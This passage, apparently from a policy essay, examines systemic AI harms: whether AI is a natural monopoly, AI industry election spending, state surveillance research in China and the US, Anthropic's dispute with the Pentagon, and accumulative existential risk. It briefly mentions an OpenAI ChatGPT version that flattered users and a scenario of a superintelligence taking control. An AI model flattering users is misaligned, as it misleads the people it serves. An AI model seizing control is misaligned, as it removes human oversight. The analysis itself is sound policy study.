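Goldstein and Salib (2026) dispute the first two steps in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the Minnesota Law Review's online edition. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, are both affiliated with the Center for AI Safety. They argue that training costs are small compared with the market. They cite estimates that GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train and that answering ChatGPT users' questions costs about $5 billion, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025.

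On those figures, one company could serve all of ChatGPT's users for $6 billion. Two companies that each trained a model and split the users would together spend $7 billion. One company is still cheaper, so AI would technically count as a natural monopoly if running costs rose in proportion to use. But the second company adds only 17 percent to the total, compared with 90 percent in the railway example. Competition can survive that much duplication, especially if competing also improves the products.

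This comparison counts only one training run. To stay at the frontier, a company also has to pay for researchers, failed experiments and a new model every few months. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading developers lose money, which they attribute mainly to spending on research and growth. A new rival would have to match much of that spending, so the barrier to entry is higher than $1 billion.

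Their main argument is that rivals don't need to match the leaders, because following closely is cheap. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months:

cost after t months = original cost × 0.5^(t/8)

At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion would cost about $125 million to match two years later. After six months, matching it would still cost about $600 million, so falling costs alone don't explain how open models stay so close behind.

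Performance also improves slowly as developers add computing power. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text scaled roughly as computing power to the exponent −0.05. A rival with a tenth of the computing power would therefore have an error only about 12 percent higher.

Small differences in accuracy can still matter. An AI agent that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake about 90 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent per step, that falls to about 61 percent. Customers with long or delicate tasks may therefore keep paying extra for the best model, though those with simple tasks, such as rewriting a letter, won't.

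Falling prices and training costs support Goldstein and Salib's argument. During 2025, OpenAI's price for a million tokens of input (tokens are short pieces of text) fell from $10 for o3 to $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, which was better than GPT-4, a model that had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. DeepSeek's figure excludes the research that made the cheap training possible, but because DeepSeek published its methods, others can reproduce the result without paying for all of that research again.

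Goldstein and Salib argue that user data matters less now because developers improve models mainly by having them attempt problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics. Engineers have to design good problems, and a billion chat logs don't help them much with that. Training too much on what users like can even make a model worse, as when OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people. Goldstein and Salib admit that user data could become important again if models learn jobs such as an electrician's by watching and guiding people at work.

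Even if AI were a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would advise governments to do nothing for now. They draw on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, economists who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize for research on how innovation drives growth. As Goldstein and Salib interpret it, this research shows that companies innovate most when they face some competition but can still profit from a breakthrough. A developer that earns high profits for a few months before cheaper rivals catch up is close to that ideal. *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* (Jamison, 2026) likewise calls the fear that a few dominant companies will stifle innovation "mostly wrong".

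Goldstein and Salib make a strong case about prices, but it doesn't address much of the worry about power. They set aside the effects of owning several links in the supply chain, and they concede that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated than models. They also imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, in which fierce competition holds four AI companies to profit margins of 1 percent. Each still has revenue of $10 trillion a year, and they call these companies immensely powerful. Even with margins that low, a company of that size could easily afford to influence elections.

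### Open models and rules that restrict access

The argument that no AI developer will gain a monopoly depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say these models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. As long as that remains true, no developer can charge much for anything an open model can do.

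Developers of open models could stop publishing them. According to a summary by PYMNTS, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has argued that technology companies repeatedly use openness to grow and then close their systems to protect their position. Two of the open developers that Goldstein and Salib name, DeepSeek and Qwen, are Chinese, and American export controls on chips could make it harder for them to keep up.

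Governments could also remove this competition by restricting access to AI, which the proponents think would entrench the companies that already lead. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence require concentrating both corporate and government power. Enforcing restrictions on access would deprive customers of their free alternative by limiting open-weight models, and would probably also limit their online access to the most capable closed models.

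This means the proponents' concern about the model market depends partly on policy. They cite open models as evidence that restrictions would fail, but open models are also a reason to think that no developer has a secure monopoly today. The argument doesn't apply to all safety rules. Kapoor and Narayanan support transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, none of which require fewer suppliers.

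### AI money in the 2026 elections

The leading AI companies are divided over restrictions, although they might be expected to campaign for them if restrictions protect incumbents. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections), gets much of its funding from OpenAI's president and investors in the company. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the network aims to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. A rival network, Public First, says it supports tighter regulation. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

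Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI developers and leading figures in the industry gave more than $180 million before the midterms to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. That is less than half a percent of the American AI market's 2025 revenue, which the report puts at about $41 billion. The report argues that the donors copied cryptocurrency companies, which had built a large fund to reward allies in both parties and punish opponents.

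*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. He lost his congressional primary in June. The race shows that AI companies' supporters can spend heavily on a single contest, but it was also a fight between two parts of the industry, and other factors may have decided the result.

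The networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and feared losing their jobs to AI. Leading the Future still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

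The results were poor. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the AI groups backed were defeated. In the first 12 competitive races with a result, the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. These totals include crypto companies' money, so they don't show how AI money did by itself. Most of the groups' victories were in seats where the candidates were "always going to win", as White (2026) puts it in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

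Voters can apparently still resist the industry, which is evidence against entrenchment. But a political fund can influence legislation without winning elections. A state legislator who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to propose an AI bill, and nobody has measured how often this happens.

Lobbying also continues regardless of who wins. The older companies still spend more than the new developers, but the new developers are catching up. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending on federal lobbying to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, about the same as in earlier years. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops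 Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

American railroads show how entrenched corporate power can become. A guest Thompson interviewed said the railroads created modern political lobbying and largely bought Congress. Congress passed a law to regulate them in 1887, but by Kshirsagar's account it took nearly two more decades to become effective. The railroads' power was not permanent, but a farmer in 1890 could do little about the rates they charged.

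### Who controls Anthropic

Shareholders can sometimes restrain a company by voting out its directors or selling to a new owner. According to Campaign Legal Center, investors value Anthropic at close to $1 trillion, and the company is moving towards a stock-market listing. But its shareholders have less control over the board than shareholders usually do, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the directors.

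This arrangement shields Anthropic's board from its investors, but that doesn't necessarily entrench Anthropic against society, because investors might use their votes to demand faster growth or less spending on safety. A board that doesn't have to please shareholders can more easily delay a profitable but dangerous model, but it can also stick with a bad decision for longer. Customers, courts and regulators would then have to correct the decision because shareholders couldn't.

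### What a bust would do to competition

Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that falling share prices could strengthen the big technology companies. After a crash like those that hit the railroads, the strongest companies could take over weakened rivals unless regulators acted first.

History supports the first part of this argument, since several industries have consolidated after crashes. Kshirsagar describes how American railroads consolidated after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's track. Electric utilities became regional monopolies after crashes in the 1930s, and a few large carriers bought up failed telecom companies after 2000.

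In each case the public still benefited, because the tracks, power plants and fibre-optic cables lasted for decades and many businesses could use them. Kshirsagar doubts that AI will leave such a legacy. He estimates that AI chips are useful for one to three years, so a new company couldn't build much of a business on a failed rival's old ones. Only companies with large profits from other products, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, could keep buying new chips.

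Some of what AI companies build would last longer. A data centre's building and grid connection can outlast several generations of chips, although a large company could buy those too. People who have downloaded open models could also keep using them after the developer goes bankrupt. Kshirsagar sees these models as the main hope for spreading AI's benefits after a crash, and suggests supporting them with public access to computing power. However, someone would still have to pay to train their successors.

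A crash would therefore probably leave fewer independent developers. How much power the survivors gained would depend on whether regulators blocked their acquisitions and on who received public money. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges governments to prepare now to refuse to rescue large technology companies. A rescue that saved only the largest companies would add to the consolidation that Wheeler fears.

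### Where the AI Now Institute parts from the proponents

The AI Now Institute, an American research organization, shares Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about corporate power and their distrust of talk about superintelligence. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* argues that AI is fundamentally about concentrating power in the hands of large technology companies. AI Now considers ChatGPT's usefulness less important than whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society.

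Narayanan and Kapoor expect large benefits from AI and want more people to have it, partly so that a few companies can't control it. AI Now thinks the benefits are overstated and wants society to reject the industry's push to build ever larger systems. It also says AI gives more power to whoever deploys it, such as an employer who monitors staff or an agency that cuts benefits. A free open model wouldn't solve that problem, because the employer could use it too.

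Narayanan and Kapoor blame inadequate testing for the faults in New York City's chatbot for business owners, while AI Now treats the chatbot as an example of millions in public money wasted on a technical answer to nontechnical problems.

Some of AI Now's evidence is out of date. In 2025 it said that AI had no profitable uses and none on the horizon, and that the industry was a bubble. Revenue has grown quickly since, and Campaign Legal Center reports that by some measures the American AI market has already passed $100 billion this year. High revenue doesn't rule out a bubble, but it makes it harder to argue that customers don't want the product. It also makes the companies' power look less temporary than AI Now suggested by calling it "vastly inflated".

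### How severe the harm could be

AI Now gives the most pessimistic account, warning that the technology industry's plans require the "unraveling of core social, political, and economic fabrics". It thinks the public can still stop them, however. Zuckerman, in *AI’s railroad to corruption*, fears a return to the tainted democracy of the Gilded Age. Narayanan and Kapoor consider concentrated power extremely serious but, like the other systemic risks, unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Goldstein and Salib expect little harm from market power and think a small amount of it could be useful.

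A survey of specialists comes closer to AI Now's position. In *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts in AI risk rated the harm that 24 risks could cause between 2025 and 2030. They expected power centralization to be among the five most severe if companies and governments took no extra precautions. The other four included weapons and cyberattacks, and AI systems with dangerous capabilities. These ratings support taking corporate power seriously, but not the proponents' claim that such risks matter far more than catastrophic ones.

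Saeri and colleagues then checked whether large companies publicly acknowledged the same risks. They examined 539 documents from 200 listed companies: the world's 100 largest and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. None acknowledged power centralization. By contrast, 11 of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the 100 largest companies acknowledged that AI could discriminate.

OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample because neither was publicly traded. Managers may also know about risks that their companies don't mention in public documents. Annual reports mainly warn investors about threats to profits, and investors may welcome a company's growing power. Companies are therefore unlikely to report that power as a risk unless regulators require them to. Saeri and colleagues recommend asking all companies to report on a standard set of AI risks, plus any particularly relevant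 to their industry and their role in AI.

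## Entrenched state power

Companies can lobby and donate, but only governments can arrest people, deport them or postpone an election. Three of the systemic risks on Narayanan and Kapoor's list concern what governments might do with AI. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute doesn't define them, but the terms have fairly settled meanings:

- *Mass surveillance* is the collection or analysis of information about a whole population, without any reason to suspect the individuals in it.
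- *Democratic backsliding* happens when an elected government weakens the courts, elections, press or other institutions that could restrain or remove it.
- *Enabling authoritarianism* means helping a government that already escapes such restraints to stay in power, for example by selling it surveillance equipment.

Each can occur without the others. A government can pack its courts without surveilling its citizens, and London has many surveillance cameras but still holds competitive elections.

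A government that simply gets better at its work gains *state capacity*, which isn't a harm. If AI helps a welfare office decide claims in two days instead of six weeks, claimants benefit and can still appeal. But the office could also use the software to find claimants who attended a protest and delay their payments. State power becomes entrenched when people can't find out about such decisions, challenge them in court or vote out the officials responsible.

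### Cheaper surveillance and fewer people to refuse

The argument that AI could entrench a government has four steps:

1. AI makes it cheap to watch everyone instead of a few suspects.
2. AI makes it cheap to act on the results, by picking out individuals and penalizing them.
3. Both tasks then need fewer officials, so fewer people are in a position to refuse, delay or talk to a journalist.
4. A government that can deter its opponents in this way is harder to remove.

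The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 to watch a country of some 16 million people. The table shows how AI changes the cost of such surveillance, using only illustrative figures for an imaginary country where 50 million adults each send 40 messages a day, or 2 billion in total.

| | Human reviewers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 10 seconds per message, 8-hour day, $100 a day each | 100 tokens per message, $0.10 per million tokens |
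| Needed each day | About 694,000 people | 200 billion tokens |
| Cost per day | About $69 million | $20,000 |
| Cost per year | About $25 billion | About $7 million |

The model is about 3,500 times cheaper, so the conclusion would hold even if the assumptions were far off. But the government must also obtain the messages, and encryption can prevent that no matter how cheap it becomes to read them.

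Acting on the results is harder. Suppose that 5,000 of the 50 million adults are organizing against the government, and that the model flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else:

share of flagged people who are organizers = 4,500 / (4,500 + 499,950) ≈ 0.9%

A government that cared about mistakes would need staff to investigate half a million people. One that mainly wanted to frighten people could automatically cancel the travel permits of all half a million and ignore the errors. So the second step depends less on the AI's accuracy than on how the government treats innocent people.

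The third step draws on cases where officials held back. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Software can identify marchers from video without anyone having to confront the crowd, though someone still has to make the arrests.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested whether surveillance AI helps a government control unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They compared these with a database of almost 3 million government contracts, about 28,000 of which were public security contracts with facial-recognition firms. In one of these security contracts, from 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a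 system to cover at least 30 million people.

Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, its purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places with more unrest buy more AI. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether unrest breaks out but is outside police control. If facial recognition suppresses unrest, the same weather should lead to less of it where police already own more of the technology. They found that each additional standard deviation of police AI weakened the weather's effect by about a quarter, or by about half where police had also bought cameras. Cameras alone didn't suppress unrest,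 and AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no significant difference.

One study found that a year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This fits the claim that AI reduces the number of people who could refuse an order, but the study doesn't show that any department bought AI for that reason.

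The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it is barely distinguishable from zero. The main results also leave out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 percent of the public security AI contracts in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained Uyghurs en masse. News reports can't show how many people stayed at home out of fear, or what happened to those the police identified. Beraja and colleagues say they don't regard AI as the main source of China's political stability.

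### Who buys surveillance AI

In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), the same team of Beraja, Kao and colleagues found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China made the most sales (250), followed by the United States (215).

Mature democracies averaged 18 import deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. But China supplied about a quarter of the deals in autocracies and weak democracies, and less than a tenth of those in mature democracies. American exports were not skewed toward autocracies and weak democracies.

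Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest. Unrest didn't raise their imports of other advanced technologies, and it didn't make mature democracies more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI.

The researchers found the deals through company announcements and news reports, so they may have missed sales that American firms preferred to keep quiet, but leaving out the United States hardly changed the results. More seriously, the researchers can't tell from a deal how the buyer used the equipment, which might direct traffic as well as track dissidents. Imports during unrest coincided with a wider weakening of political institutions, but a government that is cracking down would probably weaken those institutions anyway, so the cameras may be more a result of authoritarian rule than a cause of it.

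Both studies end before language models became common. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, apparently linked to the Chinese government, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help plan tools for monitoring social media. One user asked for a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of Uyghurs' movements. These requests are evidence of what officials wanted, but they don't establish that a working system existed.

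Facial recognition can fail to deter protesters when so many defy a ban that punishing them all would be politically damaging, even if identifying them is easy. In spring 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify and fine participants. More than 100,000 people marched through Budapest that June anyway, and the police later said they would not pursue them.

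### Government data and deportation in the United States

In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate "information silos" and share unclassified data. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office then led by Elon Musk, was already seeking access to tax, social security and personnel records. The official aim was to find waste and fraud, which would be an ordinary gain in state capacity. But a file that combines someone's address, income and benefits could also help a government punish that person.

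DOGE's use of AI was often crude. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had written a program to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program read only the beginning of each contract, and it valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. This was poor administration rather than repression, so a Reuters report from April 2025 is more relevant to entrenchment. According to its sources, Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Musk's team was using AI to search staff messages for hostility to Trump or Musk. The agency denied it. If the report was right, the government was using AI to watch officials who might refuse an order.

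Immigration enforcement links surveillance more closely to action. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for a system to help choose whom to deport. ICE agents have also used a phone app that compares people's faces with government photographs. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, told 404 Media that ICE considered a match definitive and that officers could ignore a birth certificate that contradicted it. An officer who does so gives up the judgement that might have protected a citizen from a mistaken match.

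The State Department went further and screened foreign students for their opinions. Axios reported in March 2025 that the department was using AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of them and to cancel the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas. Yet much of the work in the best-known cases needed no AI. At a trial that summer, a homeland security official testified that analysts had checked more than 5,000 names, most of them from a website that lists critics of Israel. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the policy of deporting people for such speech violated the First Amendment.

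AI could also weaken a democracy without any surveillance. Timcke (2025) argues in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding* that ownership of the technology is a more basic problem than misinformation, the usual focus. If AI shifts income to a small group of owners, they can outbid everyone else for influence over politicians and the media. Timcke provides no measurements, and the argument depends on AI widening inequality more than the evidence has shown so far.

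### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

As governments need fewer officials, they depend more on their suppliers, who, like officials, can refuse. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for the right to use its AI model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

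Both sides opposed mass surveillance but couldn't agree, because a programme could be lawful and still be mass surveillance in the ordinary sense. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it possible to search that data for patterns in millions of people's lives. Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), filed a brief on the breadth of the data that the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

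On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant for companies whose products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argued that it could hardly be an urgent danger if the department still relied on it.

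Parloff (2026), who covered a California hearing for the legal site Lawfare, calls the designation unprecedented. The department had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Law | A military procurement statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
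| Ruling | August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, 2–1 |
| Latest status | Still in effect after the September ruling | Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October |

Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The appeals court majority in Washington thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*,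 2026).

The Washington ruling leaves that designation in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government's defenders argue on democratic grounds. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute says a company can decline the government's business but can't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He has a point, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. But a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. The designation also penalized Anthropic, which estimated that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions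 of dollars. In its petition, Anthropic warns that the ruling exposes other American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Thayer's argument also assumes that officials remain accountable, and democratic backsliding removes that accountability.

The dispute only partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's framework, because they exclude military AI from their thesis. It also complicates their support for open models, because a government that can download a capable model doesn't need a supplier's permission to use it for surveillance.

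### When governments and AI companies help each other

When a government and its suppliers cooperate, each can help the other escape correction, and outsiders may never learn the terms of the arrangement. A public dispute between them would at least show people what each side wants.

China offers some evidence that the state and AI firms benefit each other. Beraja and colleagues found that facial-recognition firms produced about 49 percent more software in the two years after winning their first police contract in a place with recent unrest. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Some of the new software was for shops and other commercial customers, possibly because the firms had learned from government data. So spending on repression helped to fund innovation, which gave the police better tools. But firms without contracts suffered no detectable harm, so the contracts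 strengthened the industry without visibly protecting the winners from competition.

In his interview on Capitalisn't, Narayanan said that a merging of interests between the American government and large technology companies was "absolutely something to worry about". He singled out calls for a Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, which he considers deeply misguided because the benefits depend on diffusion.

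The clearest American example of cooperation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

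Narayanan and Kapoor support audits, and these deadlines don't entrench anyone by themselves. But if the standards became a condition of federal contracts and only the largest companies could afford to meet them, the accord would protect those companies from competition. The government would gain too if companies that depended on its goodwill became reluctant to refuse its requests. Because the commitments are voluntary, officials could also be lenient with friendly companies and strict with others, and courts would have no obvious statutory basis for stopping them.

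Publishing the audits and opening the standards to smaller developers would reduce both risks. But the deadlines cover only how companies manage their own AI, not what agencies may do with it, which was the subject of Anthropic's dispute. Anthropic is now working with one part of the government on safety while suing another, so cooperation hasn't yet made it compliant.

### Is this a problem with AI or with democracy?

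Narayanan has suggested that some of these harms shouldn't count as AI problems. On the podcast, he took comfort that fields such as medicine are already heavily regulated. His host Luigi Zingales called this wishful thinking, because powerful people in Silicon Valley want to abolish the regulations. Narayanan answered that if they succeeded, "it's not so much an AI problem, that's a democracy problem".

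He was talking about rules on medical devices and malpractice, but his reply applies at least as well to surveillance. The Stasi carried out mass surveillance without AI. American officials found many of the students they wanted to deport on a website, and a hostile president could ignore a court whatever software the government used. Narayanan and Kapoor reason the same way about election deepfakes.

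That comparison also shows a weakness in the reply. AI adds little to a political fake that an editor could make cheaply without it. But in the imaginary country above, AI turns a task that requires 694,000 people into one that costs $20,000 a day. No government could have hidden a workforce that large or easily paid for it. The Chinese results also suggest that the technology itself has a political effect, since police AI weakened unrest while AI in schools and hospitals did not.

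The reply also does not fit well with the founding essay's view of AI as an amplifier. On that view, a democracy problem that AI makes worse belongs on the list. Narayanan and Kapoor list inequality and distrust, which also have causes older than AI.

The reply raises a deeper problem for the normal-technology view as a whole, which relies on regulators, courts and professional standards to slow AI wherever mistakes could do serious harm. If AI helps a government weaken those institutions, it also weakens the limits on its own spread. Slow diffusion offers less protection in policing than in medicine, because a government can exempt its own police from the rules. In China, police bought more facial recognition technology within three months of unrest.

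Narayanan's point is more useful as advice about remedies. If the underlying problem is unaccountable government, restricting AI models will achieve less than limiting the data agencies can combine, requiring warrants for data they buy, and protecting officials who refuse unlawful orders. He told Zingales that a society that dismantles its civil liberties in pursuit of AI would suffer many of the harms without getting the promised benefits.

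### How severe the harm is held to be

Narayanan and Kapoor don't rate the three harms from state power separately from the other systemic risks. Beraja and colleagues describe a stable "AI-tocracy" in which such harm could last, because innovation keeps an autocratic government in power and the government keeps paying for innovation. They add that this isn't inevitable, because autocrats may still scare off innovators by seizing their property.

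Xinjiang shows how severe the harm can be. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked Chinese documents about a police computer system that combined data from checkpoints, cameras and phones. In one week in June 2017, the system flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for its detention camps. The region had advertised close to 100,000 security jobs in the preceding year, so the software increased what a very large police force could do rather than replacing it.

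## How severe the four harms are said to be

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor judge systemic risks in general to be extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. The mass detention in Xinjiang, for example, is among the worst harms in which AI has played a part, but it doesn't threaten humanity's survival. Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate how likely any systemic risk is or how much damage it would do, so "extremely serious" could mean a fall of a few percentage points in labour's share of income or a dictatorship that lasts for generations.

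The claim that these systemic risks are not existential is also partly a matter of definition. Narayanan and Kapoor limit the category to harms short of catastrophe, so it would exclude inequality so extreme that society never recovered. They leave open whether a harm that starts in the category can become catastrophic.

### Comparing the four harms

The table compares the four harms using the evidence so far and the worst outcomes that researchers describe.

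| Harm | Whom it reaches | How badly | How soon | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality | Potentially most workers; so far, perhaps young people seeking office jobs | Lower pay or a delayed career, poverty for some | Hiring has changed, pay hardly at all | Taxes and labour law can reduce it, but this may take decades |
| Eroded trust | Anyone who relies on letters, recordings or news | Small losses for most people, larger ones where local news disappears | Under way for job applications, unclear for video | Months for an employer, years for a town without a newspaper |
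| Monoculture | A minority of applicants, and everyone who depends on a shared supplier | Exclusion from work or credit; outages of hours or days | Already present in older hiring software | Fairly easy if suppliers repair or vary their models |
| Entrenched power | Whole populations | Anything from high prices to detention | Already present in some countries | Hardest, because it disables the usual remedies |

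The severity of a harm depends on how much each person loses as well as how many people are affected. If a thousand workers on equal pay each lose 1 percent of it, their total loss is the same as if ten of them lost everything, but most people would think the second outcome worse. Monoculture in hiring may therefore be a grave harm even if it shuts out few people, while a small, widespread fall in wages may be easier to bear.

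Entrenched power is arguably the most severe of the four harms, because it is by definition hard to undo and it affects how easily people can undo the other three. A government can tax AI profits, fund newspapers or order audits of hiring software, but only if the companies and officials who benefit from the status quo can't block these measures. State power is more worrying than corporate power in this respect, because companies can lose their lead to rivals, as OpenAI did among business customers, and can't arrest people to prevent it.

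### When smaller harms accumulate

Narayanan and Kapoor relate their position to a distinction that the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper describes two ways AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. A *decisive* risk is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence taking control. An *accumulative* risk is a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

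On the accumulative path, a disruption starts in one part of society and spreads to others that depend on it. Several disruptions then make each other worse, until a modest shock can bring the system down. For example, a government might increase surveillance, citizens might resist, and the government might respond with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Surveillance is everywhere, and fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. Regional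 conflicts grow into larger wars.

Narayanan and Kapoor say the shift in focus they recommend roughly matches Kasirzadeh's distinction, with two differences. Her account relies heavily on attackers, while they worry about ordinary profit-seeking. They also think the accumulated harm is unlikely to be existential.

The first difference is smaller than it looks. Kasirzadeh's definition requires only "a triggering event", which could be a financial crash, although her scenario includes cybercriminals and bioterrorists. Narayanan and Kapoor also list several of the conditions that make her imagined society fragile, such as lost jobs, concentrated wealth and mass surveillance.

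The second difference depends on whether societies can recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. But most economies recovered, so the pandemic is weaker evidence that a crisis can become permanent than that it can spread. To show that a collapse would be existential, Kasirzadeh would also need to explain why no surviving region could rebuild.

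The two accounts also lead to partly different policies. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share warnings, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for several regulators. She would combine this with central control of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear nonproliferation. Narayanan and Kapoor reject central control because concentrating power would worsen one of the accumulating harms.

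### If society no longer needs people

People could also lose control of society without any collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because people steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. Companies need staff, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so the ability to refuse to take part gives ordinary people influence.

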